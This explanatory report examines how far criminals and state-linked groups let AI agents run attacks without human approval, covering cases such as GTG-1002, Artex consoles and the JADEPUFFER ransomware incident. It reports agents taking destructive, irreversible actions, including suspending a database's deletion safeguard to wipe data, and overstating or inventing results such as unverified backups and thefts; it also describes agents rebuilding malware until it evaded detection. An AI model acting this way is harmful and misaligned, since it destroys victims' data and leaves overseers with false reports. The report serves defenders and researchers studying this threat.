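# Criminals who let AI agents run unsupervised: motives, harms and what providers can stop

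## What does it mean to give an AI agent full autonomy in a crime?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It plans, acts, reads the result and repeats this until it judges that its goal is met. Companies use agents to write software and answer customers. Some criminals use them to break into computer networks and extort money. Some of these criminals now set the goal, start the agent and let it act without further approval.

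An agent's operator is the person or group that sets its goal and starts it. In most of what follows, the operator is a criminal. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The two have little contact. The operator opens or steals an account, and the provider sees the requests sent to the model and the replies it returns.

### The cycle and the checkpoint

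Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for software developers, describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). On each pass, the model reads the goal and the record of what has happened, then writes out the next action. The surrounding software performs that action and adds the outcome to the record, and the cycle repeats. An agent fixing a faulty program will run the tests, find a failure, change the code and run the tests again, perhaps dozens of times. The same cycle is an offensive loop when it is directed at someone else's systems.

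The cycle can run without a person. Developers can add checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a human to approve, correct or stop it. They also commonly add stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of passes, but such a limit is not a checkpoint because nobody reviews the agent's work when it reaches the limit.

Full delegation means running an agent from launch to result without it stopping for human approval. This includes cases where the operator watches the agent's log and could shut it down. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) puts this arrangement at the top of a five-level scale, where the user can read the activity log but cannot change the agent's course, and the only control is an emergency off-switch.

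A checkpoint can also do very little. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that lawful users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. A log full of approvals is therefore weak evidence that a human was directing the agent.

### The decisions an operator can hand over

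Extortion by computer involves several decisions, and an operator can keep some while giving away others. The usual form is ransomware: software that encrypts a victim's data, scrambling it so that only the holder of a key can read it, after which the attacker sells the key back. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency (NCSC and NCA) set out how the trade works in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023). Drawing on their account, the decisions are roughly these:

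- Choosing the victim. Most ransomware crews do not begin with a name. They or their suppliers collect access to many networks and filter it afterwards for organisations likely to pay, so this decision often comes second.
- Obtaining access and infrastructure, meaning the way in and also the servers, accounts and payment addresses that the attack needs. Brokers sell ready-made access to a company for thousands of dollars.
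- Carrying out the intrusion, from the first foothold to the systems the victim cannot do without.
- Judging what is valuable. The answer shapes the extortion. Some groups lock the systems of manufacturers and logistics firms, which cannot work without them, but only steal data from law firms and healthcare services, where the threat of publication does the work.
- Destroying or encrypting data, usually the hardest step to reverse.
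- Demanding money: the sum, the deadline, the haggling, and turning the payment into something the criminal can spend.
- Stopping. The attack has to end at some point, whether after payment, after a refusal, or on the discovery that this is the wrong victim. An operator who sets no checkpoint hands over this decision too, whether or not it crossed his mind.

Criminals were dividing up this work long before they had AI agents. NCSC and NCA describe how different people can perform each function and sell it to one another as a service. The most common arrangement is "ransomware as a service", in which one group supplies the software and independent affiliates break into victims' networks for a share of the ransom. Some suppliers vet the victim before handing over the software, while others object only after an attack, by refusing the affiliate further business. When an affiliate of the LockBit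 group attacked Royal Mail, the British postal company, LockBit reportedly denied responsibility until it had worked out which affiliate was behind the attack. So even before agents, a crime boss might not know whom his operation had just hit. But when an affiliate carries out the attack, at least one person is normally looking at the victim's network when the damage starts.

### One attack, three ways

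Suppose an operator sets an agent to extort a company, and the agent gets into the network of a furniture wholesaler with sixty employees. One computer on that network belongs to a small charity that rents two rooms upstairs and shares the internet connection. The model, tools and victim are the same in each version of this hypothetical case.

In the first case, the operator approves every step. The agent proposes five companies and he rejects two. It asks before it enters the wholesaler's network and again before it opens each new machine. It reports finding folders of contracts and payroll records, and he tells it to copy the contracts. When it lists the machines it proposes to encrypt, he asks about one that looks out of place, learns about the charity and takes the machine off the list, perhaps out of scruple or because attacking a charity would bring press coverage and no money. He writes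 the demand himself. The attack takes eleven days, most of which the agent spends waiting for him to wake up or come home.

Now he approves only two things, the victim and the encryption. He picks the wholesaler, and the agent works alone through the night. In the morning he finds a summary and a list of forty machines. The charity's computer is number thirty-one, under a name he doesn't recognize, and he approves the encryption. He has kept a checkpoint at the most destructive step, but he has only the agent's summary to base his decision on.

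In a fully autonomous ransomware attack, the operator enters a goal and a payment address, then leaves the agent to run without approving any of its steps. The agent might choose a wholesaler, break into its network, copy its payroll records and contracts, encrypt all forty of its machines, and demand a ransom it has calculated from the company's accounts. The operator learns the victim's name only when he sees the result.

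*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for using AI models to build and test software, has labels for these positions. A person who approves each action is "in the loop". A person who sets limits in advance and can veto actions or halt the AI while it runs is "on the loop". A person who learns what it did only afterwards, or never, is "out of the loop". The first version is "in the loop" and the last is "out of the loop". The middle one gives the operator less control than "on the loop", because a sleeping operator can't veto anything, and criminal arrangements will often fall between labels in this way.

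Removing the checkpoints also changes where mistakes come from. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework that ExxonMobil engineers wrote for their own company's agents, observes that once humans set only goals and constraints, failures come more often from errors in design or specification than from slips in execution. In the invented case, the specification was a goal and a payment address, with no mention of other people's computers.

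### Scripts, botnets and worms

Attacks have run unattended for decades, so the absence of a human cannot be what sets an agent apart. A script is a file of commands that a computer carries out in order. If the situation differs from what the author expected, the script fails or keeps running anyway. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that need no supervision but carry out their controller's latest order. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the yearly assessment of online crime by the EU police agency Europol, describes one botnet, Smokeloader, as a pay-per-install service that gave paying criminals access to victims' machines for purposes ranging from recording keystrokes to planting ransomware.

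A worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, comes closest to an agent in its effects. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Later that year, NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. Both worms spread without anyone approving each infection. But each relied on a fixed set of ways in that its creators had chosen beforehand, and repairing those flaws was enough to interrupt the spread.

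Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, call this "encoded logic" and contrast it with "generated logic", which a language model produces on the spot for each target. They then built an experimental worm that copies itself and uses generated logic. In fifteen week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it took control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20, with no human steering it. It exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended, so no list written before then could have included them. The categories can therefore merge, at least in a laboratory.

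An operator can foresee less of what an agent will do than of what a script or worm will do. Someone who writes a script or worm could, with patience, read the code and know every kind of action it will ever take. An agent's operator knows only the goal and the tools in advance, because the agent produces the steps as it runs. A checkpoint therefore matters more for an agent than for a script, since it may be the first chance for any human to learn what the next step is.

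Some attacks fall between scripts and agents. Anthropic distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which a programmer sets the steps in advance and a language model carries out some of them. Malicious software that uses a model for one set task, such as writing a ransom note, is a workflow in this sense and much closer to a script, even if reports about it often mention AI.

### Why "autonomous" misleads

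The agent was equally skilled in all three versions of the wholesaler's bad week, and only how often it had to wait for approval changed. Capability is what an agent can do, and autonomy is how far it acts without anyone's approval. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Zheng and colleagues compare such an agent to an employee who could do a task unaided but still needs a signature. A mediocre agent, meanwhile, can run alone on a simple job.

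In that scheme, an organisation first assesses what an agent can do, then grants it at most that much freedom, and usually less. A criminal has no such procedure, and can launch an agent that isn't capable enough for the job and give it no checkpoints. The attack is then fully autonomous even if it fails, possibly after wrecking somebody's data. Equally, we can't tell from a high success rate who approved what.

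Headlines confuse autonomy with capability partly because researchers do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy evaluations, points out that most of them rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring autonomy directly by letting the agent try a task alone, adding human help a little at a time, and recording the least help with which it passes. Nobody can run that test on a criminal's agent after the fact, so investigators have to use logs, if they can get them, to reconstruct what the human did.

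Marketing also blurs what "fully autonomous" means. XBOW, an AI system that looks for security flaws, topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward people who report such flaws. Its makers called it "fully autonomous", but Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, notes that the company's own staff reviewed the findings before submitting them. His scepticism about what AI systems can do looks less justified now than it did in 2025, but the objection to the label still holds, because human review is a checkpoint however capable the system is. Europol similarly reports that criminals have begun using agents "capable of autonomously conducting entire criminal workflows", which describes what the agents can do but not how often criminals have let them do it.

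The percentage of work an AI agent does is also a poor measure of its autonomy, because a person can do a tenth of the work and still make every decision that matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relays a developer's account from November 2025 of a state-linked intrusion in which the attacker automated 80–90% of the effort, with humans involved only at critical decision points. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, a security firm's analysis of the same campaign, adds that people set the objectives and had to come back to check the agent's claims, some of which were false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found no reports, as of February, of general-purpose AI conducting a real attack from end to end, but the JADEPUFFER extortion attack has since made that finding out of date.

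Few criminal cases are well documented, so what follows also uses some evidence from state-linked groups, labelled as such. Both fields draw the line for full autonomy in the same place. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), which concerns weapons that states deploy, excludes any system in which a human authorises each action against each target. An agent should make much the same mistakes inside a network whoever started it, so that evidence applies to criminals too. But spies rarely send ransom demands, and they have reasons for patience and secrecy that an extortionist may lack, so the steps at which they require human approval are a poor guide to where a criminal would require it.

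## How much have attackers really handed over?

Most attackers who use AI agents let the agents do the breaking in but still choose the victims themselves. A few have let agents run for hours or days without new instructions, and the best-documented of those campaigns earned nothing. The public record begins in summer 2025, and nearly all of it comes from the providers whose models the attackers used and from security firms that found traces of the attacks.

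### Two campaigns in 2025

The earliest well-described case is a criminal who used Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic builds on its model Claude, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) counts at least 17 organisations potentially affected in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The operator wrote standing instructions on preferred methods and which targets to prioritise. Within those limits, Claude chose how to get through each network and which data to copy. It read stolen financial records to judge what a victim could pay, then wrote the ransom notes, most of which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. It also drew up "profit plans" comparing blackmail of the whole organisation with selling the data or blackmailing individual donors. Since these plans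 set out options to choose from, the operator probably still made the final decisions about money.

Anthropic has described this case in two ways. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*). Three months later, Anthropic wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that humans had been "very much in the loop". Both can be true if the agent worked at every stage while a person kept steering it. The August report includes a sample session summary, which Anthropic labels as simulated, that lists disabled confirmations. The operator seems to have stopped approving individual actions but kept giving orders.

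The November document is mainly about a different operator, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 (GTG is its prefix for groups that misuse its models). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The 80–90% figure comes from this campaign. Anthropic estimated it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which at their peak came several times a second, far faster than anyone types.

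Most of what remained for the humans was deciding. They picked the targets. They approved the move from studying a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic gives two worked examples of how the time was split:

- Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way into a network, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.
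- Claude spent two to six hours inside a database, copying and sorting its contents, and a human spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep.

As in the middle version of the furniture wholesaler's story, the humans worked from the agent's summaries, but here the summaries were unreliable. Claude "frequently overstated findings", according to Anthropic, and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic called the need to check every result an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. So although GTG-1002's agents did nearly all the hands-on work, the operation was still some way short of full delegation.

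### A ministry's network with the prompts switched off

In July 2026 an attacker left three folders open to the internet on a server in Hong Kong. The security company Hunt.io and a journalist, Bob Diachenko, copied them while the intrusion was still under way. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) reports that the 585 files held attack code, stolen credentials and the logs of an AI agent working inside the Thai finance ministry's network. The agent was Hermes, a popular open-source program with many lawful users. Its operator had switched on a mode that lets it run potentially dangerous commands without asking for human approval. Hunt.io and Diachenko treat the attack as espionage but name no group. A Chinese word in a password and a key for a Chinese scanning service are at most hints about who was behind it.

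Hunt.io and Diachenko describe the attack as "largely driven" by Hermes, but the logs don't fully support that. Five files record the agent's actions. It looked for ways to gain higher privileges on ministry machines, listed the services running there and, on the operator's instructions, searched a web folder containing staff records going back to 2012. Many of the other files are scripts written for particular ministry systems, which a person could have run by hand. Hunt.io and Diachenko could not tell how the attacker first got in, and they found no sign that data had left the network.

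Switching off approval prompts removes the checkpoints within a task, but how much control an attacker hands over also depends on the size of the task. If an operator assigns ten-minute jobs and reads each result before choosing the next, a person is still directing the attack, even though each job runs without approval. The Thai logs fit that pattern at least as well as they fit an agent left to attack a ministry on its own.

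The damage from an attack on Taiwan that summer is better confirmed, though the degree of autonomy is not. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the operator combined Hermes with another open-source agent and reached the national nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and a government email system. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August 2026 without blaming a particular state. An executive at Dream Security, a private firm, claimed that this degree of autonomy was unprecedented in an attack on a government.

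### Work that went on while its owners were away

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Two of the espionage cases show how wide a range of operations the word "autonomous" can describe.

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation whose activity matches public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard. It had more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A human chose each target and otherwise stepped in mainly to revise the agents' instructions. The agents set up the group's servers and sent its deceptive emails. They also checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud storage with nobody involved.

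GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive security. They targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic writes that the group's collection and vulnerability research "kept operating while its owners were away", but neither activity was itself an attack. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule to gather publicly accessible material, such as US military websites and contract notices. Other agents searched security products for unknown flaws and tested the results on the group's own copies. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. That research can lead to serious harm later, but it doesn't touch a victim's network.

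The group's agents did come closer to victims when scanning. Each round of findings added targets to the next, so the agents were partly choosing the victims. But when the automated work opened a way into a real network, the operators joined in. They reserved their hands-on work for victims inside China, although the agents were scanning governments abroad.

Criminals in the same report handed over at least as much. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking extortionist who wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, used agents in two ways at the same time. In one, the operator wrote a file defining each target, and agents worked through it and reported back. In the other, agents attacked live web applications without human supervision. Anthropic says this operator's agents, like those of suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, worked against several victims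 for hours or days with minimal human input.

Even so, Anthropic finds that, in general, "humans have retained the decisions that matter most to them", which it says are choosing targets, turning the results into money and reviewing what the agents brought back. It adds that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations where a human directed every step.

### Inside the Artex consoles

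Artex is an open-source program that connects language models to hacking tools. Its developer published it in July 2026 for security teams to test systems they own or have permission to attack. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), various malicious actors had been using it since at least August. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies were already circulating.

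The security firm Check Point then found ten Artex installations whose owners had left their entire databases open. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) presents the results, and Gibson's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) gives the details. The databases contained the operators' instructions, the models they chose and the steps the agents took afterwards. Most accounts of agent-run attacks instead reconstruct the operator's role from the traffic to a model or the traces on a server.

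In one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, the operator set the goals and gave no further prompts. The agents worked on 292 objectives, exchanged 400,791 messages and recorded 230 findings. That is about 1,400 messages per objective, though some may be agents talking to one another rather than acting against a victim. The agents found serious weaknesses, but the campaign earned $0. When a server replied that a request had succeeded, they sometimes concluded that they had stolen something. GTG-1002's agents had made similar mistakes, but a human was checking their work, whereas in this campaign nobody typed a correction.

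This campaign comes closest to full delegation among the cases here that have records from the operator's side. Other operators in the exposed databases were only a little more involved. They checked progress, asked whether a target had been compromised and occasionally changed priorities. Gibson reports that in one case the agents independently identified and carried out a supply-chain compromise, attacking a supplier to reach its customers. An operator who sets a broad goal can therefore let agents choose some of the victims without ever deciding to.

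Artex is harmful despite the $0. In October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a campaign that had taken data from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI says about 67,000 people had their personal information stolen.

An attacker who uses Artex may still be directing its agents. The security firm CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) also traces the program to a China-linked espionage group. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, and attacks from a single console reached at least 14 countries in 11 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). But Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, a commentary on CrowdStrike's findings, describes a human operator directing a hierarchy of agents throughout.

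Counts of consoles have similar limits. The Hacker News (2026) reports in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* that researchers had found 8,427 exposed Artex consoles by late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. Many of the consoles belong to researchers and professional testers, and a console that moves to a new address is counted twice. The figures are good evidence that withdrawing the code failed to contain it, but they give little indication of how many criminals use Artex and none of how closely those criminals watch it.

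### Google's "first" fully automated attack

On 16 November 2026 Google's threat intelligence team published findings about exploit_agent, a system that Russian-speaking hackers had used. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, presents this as the first attack of its kind. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, the system started from security patches, which are repairs that software makers publish for known flaws, and produced working attacks without human involvement.

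That is a large step, because preparing a way to break in used to take skills few people had. But it covers only part of a crime. A system can create and launch an attack by itself while a person still chooses the victims and sells the stolen data.

Which attack counts as "first" also depends on the definition. A year earlier Anthropic had called GTG-1002 the first documented attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", and Check Point had reported the Artex cryptocurrency campaign eleven days before Google's announcement. Each company was describing a different part of the work and a different degree of supervision, so their claims don't strictly contradict one another, but they can't be ranked on a single scale either.

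Google's earlier findings were more modest. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected China-linked group that had used agents to explore a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform and check them for weaknesses. Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reports that by November Google was seeing both state groups and criminals adopt frameworks that coordinate several agents.

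GTG-1002 had to develop its own agent framework in 2025, but Anthropic says public frameworks such as PentAGI now give anyone who downloads them much of the same structure. It found GTG-50020 and a politically motivated hacker relying on such tools. The Hacker News groups PentAGI and Cairn, another public framework, with Artex because all three run on the attacker's own server and leave no program to find on the victim's machine.

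Otto reports that Google's analysts found these tools trade stealth for speed and leave conspicuous forensic traces even when they succeed. Some of the behaviour is recognisably mechanical. The Hacker News gives the example of sign-in attempts spaced exactly one second apart, a pattern that persists when someone renames or modifies the program.

### Which decisions went to the agent

The table sorts the main cases by who made each decision. "Directed" means a human steered the agent but did not necessarily approve each action. A dash means the point is unclear from the accounts cited here.

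| Case | Choosing the victim | Getting in | Working inside the network | Choosing what to take | Making money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | Both | Both | Agent, directed | Agent | Agent set sums and wrote demands; human probably chose the plan |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Human | Agent, after approval | Agent, after approval | Agent sorted, human approved | Espionage |
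| Thai finance ministry, 2026 | Probably human | – | Agent, at least partly task by task | – | Espionage |
| GTG-20006, 2025–26 | Human | Agent, directed | Agent, directed; some scheduled jobs alone | Agent collected, human reviewed | Espionage |
| GTG-10007, 2025–26 | Both | Both | Both | – | Espionage |
| Artex cryptocurrency campaign, 2026 | Human set the goals | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent tried to steal funds directly; earned $0 |
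| China-linked group using Artex, 2026 | Human | Agent, directed | Agent, directed | – | Espionage |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | – | Agent | – | – | – |

Attackers delegate most in the middle of an attack, where the work is long and technical, and less at the start. The end is harder to judge because five of the eight cases are espionage, so the money column covers only two criminals. One let an agent calculate ransoms but probably chose among its plans. The other let agents carry out the theft and got nothing.

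The table has no column for encrypting or destroying data, because none of these accounts describes an agent making that decision. JADEPUFFER, in which an agent ran an extortion attack by itself, needs to be considered separately. The table also has no column for stopping. In the cases on Claude, Anthropic banned the operators, so we can't know when they or their agents would have stopped.

### Fraud and scams

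Fraud seems well suited to unattended agents because much of it is conversation and paperwork. The cases in Anthropic's August 2025 report include a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service selling synthetic identities. The company's September 2026 report lists scams and fraud among seven areas of harm and mentions a network of fake dating apps. But a romance scam would look the same to the victim whether a person approved every message or nobody did.

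Some of the automation is closer to a fixed workflow than to an agent. GTG-50020, for example, ran bots that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got them through identity checks and stored them for later use. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes services whose AI voice agents phone people and steal their one-time passcodes. These are stronger candidates for unsupervised agents. The model presumably handles each call alone, because nobody could approve every sentence during a live conversation, but someone may still choose whom to call and what to do with the passcode. Neither account includes a record of the operator's instructions, so both are weaker evidence about supervision than the logs and databases from the hacking cases.

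### How far to trust the accounts

A provider sees only what passes through its own models, as Anthropic acknowledged about GTG-1002. If the operators did some of the work by hand or with another company's model, Anthropic's logs would not show it, and Claude's true share could be lower than the estimated 80–90%. Outsiders had little to check the estimate against. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) notes that Anthropic released no technical traces of the campaign, and that independent researchers disputed the disclosure for this reason. The digest contrasts this case with the breach of nine Mexican government agencies a few months later, which left a forensic record. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists technical traces for several groups, so others can test more of it.

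Records from the operator's side are better evidence of delegation because they contain the operator's instructions. The Artex databases are the best of these records, but they can miss supervision, since an operator can watch a screen for hours without typing anything. Their ten careless owners also may not be typical of other operators.

Security firms sell defences, so they have a commercial interest in making threats sound serious. In July 2026 Check Point Research announced that AI "now runs the operation". Around the same time, an executive at the company told a reporter that the shift did not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking, according to Defense One (2026). The interview was more careful, but the announcement probably reached more people. Commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, though. Check Point also published the $0 figure, which it would have had little reason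 to invent if it wanted to frighten customers.

Several reports can also rest on a single source. The FBI notice's figure of over 1,600 exposed Artex consoles comes from outside researchers and matches Check Point's count of 1,608, so the notice doesn't independently confirm how far Artex has spread. Bot Mutiny points out that neither CrowdStrike's report on the espionage campaign that used Artex nor the news coverage of it cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

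The larger problem is that the known attacks skew towards operators who are careless or in a hurry. Check Point says, according to IT Voice, that attackers' mistakes or providers' monitoring exposed every operation in its own report, and that victims' defences exposed none. The noisy traces that Google describes add to the skew. Someone who runs a model on private hardware and locks the server would be largely missing from the record. That person might supervise the agent closely or ignore it for a week, so the known cases could understate or overstate how much attackers delegate.

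Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel activity it found rather than typical misuse, which favours operations that achieved something or tried something new. An agent that fails to enter a network may leave its target with nothing to report. The failed cryptocurrency campaign is public only because its operator left a database open, and nobody knows how many similar campaigns failed without being exposed.

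## What happened when an agent ran an extortion attack by itself?

In late June 2026, an AI agent broke into a database server, encrypted 1,342 records, began deleting entire databases and left a ransom note. Apparently no one approved its steps, and the owner probably could not have recovered the data by paying the ransom. The cloud security firm Sysdig published the case on 1 July. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) assessed it as the first documented extortion operation run by a language model from start to finish.

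Michael Clark is Sysdig's director of threat research. His team calls the operator JADEPUFFER, though many later reports use that name for the agent. WatchGuard, another security firm, notes in its entry *JADEPUFFER* that most of what is known about the case comes from Sysdig.

### From the break-in to the ransom note

The attack involved two machines. The first, which the agent used as a base, ran Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications. The second, the real target, was a database server elsewhere on the internet.

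The agent searched the first server for anything that would get it into other systems, such as passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to paid AI and cloud services. It copied the server's database, read the copies and deleted them. It then explored the internal network, found a file store and opened the files whose names suggested passwords. Before moving on, it set the server to contact the attacker's machine every half hour.

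The agent entered the second server with an administrator's password that Sysdig had not seen it steal. The server held configuration records, the settings a group of applications needed to run. The agent created an administrator account for itself and spent about eight minutes looking for a way to get from the database into the machine running it. Then it encrypted all 1,342 records, deleted the originals and their history, and left a note in the database with a Bitcoin address and an email address. Two minutes later it rewrote the note to include the exact count. It then turned to whole databases, some of which appeared from their names to hold customer and user data.

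The note, as Clark reproduces it, includes no sum or deadline. In it, the agent claimed to have encrypted customer data as well, but Clark doesn't describe any encryption of that data, only attempts to delete the databases that seem to have held it.

### Evidence that a model was at work

Sysdig saw more than 600 distinct pieces of code arrive through the first server and inferred from them that an agent had probably written them, though it never saw the agent itself.

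The code was full of comments in plain English explaining why each step came next. One introduced a list of "High-ROI databases to drop" (ROI is return on investment). People rarely annotate a command they will run once and throw away, whereas language models do so by default. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have copied it from a chatbot and sent it.

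The timing makes it unlikely that a person was writing the agent's commands. At one point the agent's new administrator account failed to log in. Twelve seconds later the agent was testing two possible causes at once, and 19 seconds after that it sent fifteen lines of code that deleted the account and rebuilt it correctly. Nobody reads an error, finds the cause and writes a fix in 31 seconds. A person could have approved the fix in that time, but approving 600 steps in what Clark calls a "compressed window" would have been tedious, though he doesn't say how long the window was.

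Clark's other main piece of evidence is the agent's response to text that someone had planted on the target. The agent took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text, which a fixed script could not have done. A person could have understood it, but could not have carried out the rest of the attack as fast. Clark doesn't reveal the text or the action, so outsiders can't judge how strong this evidence is. He says the response recurred in sessions weeks apart, so either a person or a schedule must have started the agent more than once.

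### The argument over "autonomous"

On 6 July the case reached a wider audience through headlines such as The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack with no human* (2026). But Clark told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026), that a human "still set up and pointed the operation", provided its servers and chose the victim. According to ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, Clark said this person also found the credentials for the break-in.

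The last point is less certain than the others. Clark wrote in his report that the origin of the administrator's password was unknown. CyberScoop infers that a person must have obtained it in an earlier compromise, because the agent did not take it from the victim's systems during the attack. That is plausible, but an earlier run of the agent could also have stolen it.

Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel, quoted in Scholes (2026), *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, complained that second-hand reports of the attack had lost sight of the operator, who remains accountable. He worried that readers would imagine agents choosing targets on their own. The security firm NCC Group called JADEPUFFER "fully autonomous" and able to attack "without human instruction" in its press release, *Monthly Threat Pulse* (2026). But according to Campus Technology's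 *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), which summarises the firm's full report for the same month, humans chose the target and set up the infrastructure.

Much of this disagreement is about how much of the crime an agent must carry out to count as "autonomous". An operator who picks the victim, rents the servers and hands over a password is still delegating fully if they then start the agent and never approve another step. Clark's interview therefore reduces the part of the crime attributed to the agent, but it doesn't show that anyone supervised the agent while it worked.

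Clark's report doesn't prove that nobody was directing the agent. Sysdig had no access to the agent's instructions or settings, and Clark doesn't name the model behind it. CyberScoop reports evidence that the attack used several models, but Clark's report describes the keys CyberScoop mentions, for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini, as things the agent was trying to steal.

The claim that this was the first such attack holds up reasonably well if it covers only the stretch from break-in to ransom note, but not if it includes choosing the victim and preparing the servers. By late August, even *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast with Clark as a guest, called the case "one of the first". Not all later attacks have been more autonomous. In November, the security firm Bitdefender's *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) described a ransomware attack on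 European schools as part human and part agent.

### The lost key and other errors

Ransomware makes money only if the victim believes that paying will bring the data back. This agent generated a random encryption key, printed it once as output, and did not save it or send it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim therefore could not recover the records even by paying.

He may be right, but if the printed key got back to the agent, it could still be in a log on the operator's machine, where Sysdig could not look. The operator would have to realise it was there and find it. Sysdig's evidence does show that the attack code had no way to return the data.

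It isn't clear why the keys were lost. Walton thinks an amateur let a model run unsupervised without making sure it would store them. According to Campus Technology, NCC Group couldn't tell whether the loss was deliberate or a mistake, and said the whole attack might have been a proof of concept. In that case, losing the keys would hardly matter to the operator. But the note gave a working email address, which turned up again in July, and this suggests that he did want to hear from victims.

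Deleting whole databases made even less commercial sense, since an extortionist who deletes data without keeping a copy has nothing to sell back or publish. The agent chose these databases for their value, and in one comment it justified deleting a database because it was the largest. When the system blocked one deletion to protect linked records, the agent worked out why, suspended the protection and tried again. It was good at getting individual steps to work but much worse at noticing that they were ruining the extortion. However, without seeing the agent's instructions, nobody can rule out that the operator had asked for destruction.

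The agent did give a reason to think the deletions were safe, writing in its comments that the data was already backed up to another server, whose address it included. Sysdig found no sign that any data had been sent there, and the address appears nowhere else in the attack. Clark treats the backup as the agent's unverified claim, but he is less careful elsewhere. He lists the machine as an "Exfil / staging server" and told CyberScoop about the staging server "used for the stolen data".

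Such a comment could arise in several ways. The model may have made up the backup, much as the agents in GTG-1002 and the Artex cryptocurrency campaign reported successes that had not happened. The operator may have told it that a backup existed, or would exist by then. Or a copy of the data may have left by a route that Sysdig wasn't watching. Only in the last case would anyone still have the data, and there is no evidence for it.

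The payment address may be the strangest error. It is a standard example in Bitcoin developer documentation, so it must appear many times in language models' training data. It is also a live wallet, with 737 transactions and about 46 bitcoin received, and whoever controls it moves every deposit out immediately. Clark offers two explanations. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to a stranger who collects whatever people send there, or the operator may control the wallet.

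Clark says his data can't distinguish between the two explanations, but the second is less likely. Bitcoin addresses are the output of a cryptographic calculation, so two people don't arrive at the same one by accident. The operator would have to control the documentation's example wallet or have obtained its owner's keys. More likely, the model filled in a familiar address, or the operator pasted the example into his instructions and forgot to replace it. Walton assumes the operator never supplied an address. Whether the model or the operator supplied the example address, a victim who paid would have sent the ransom to a stranger. Clark doesn't link any of the wallet's deposits to this attack.

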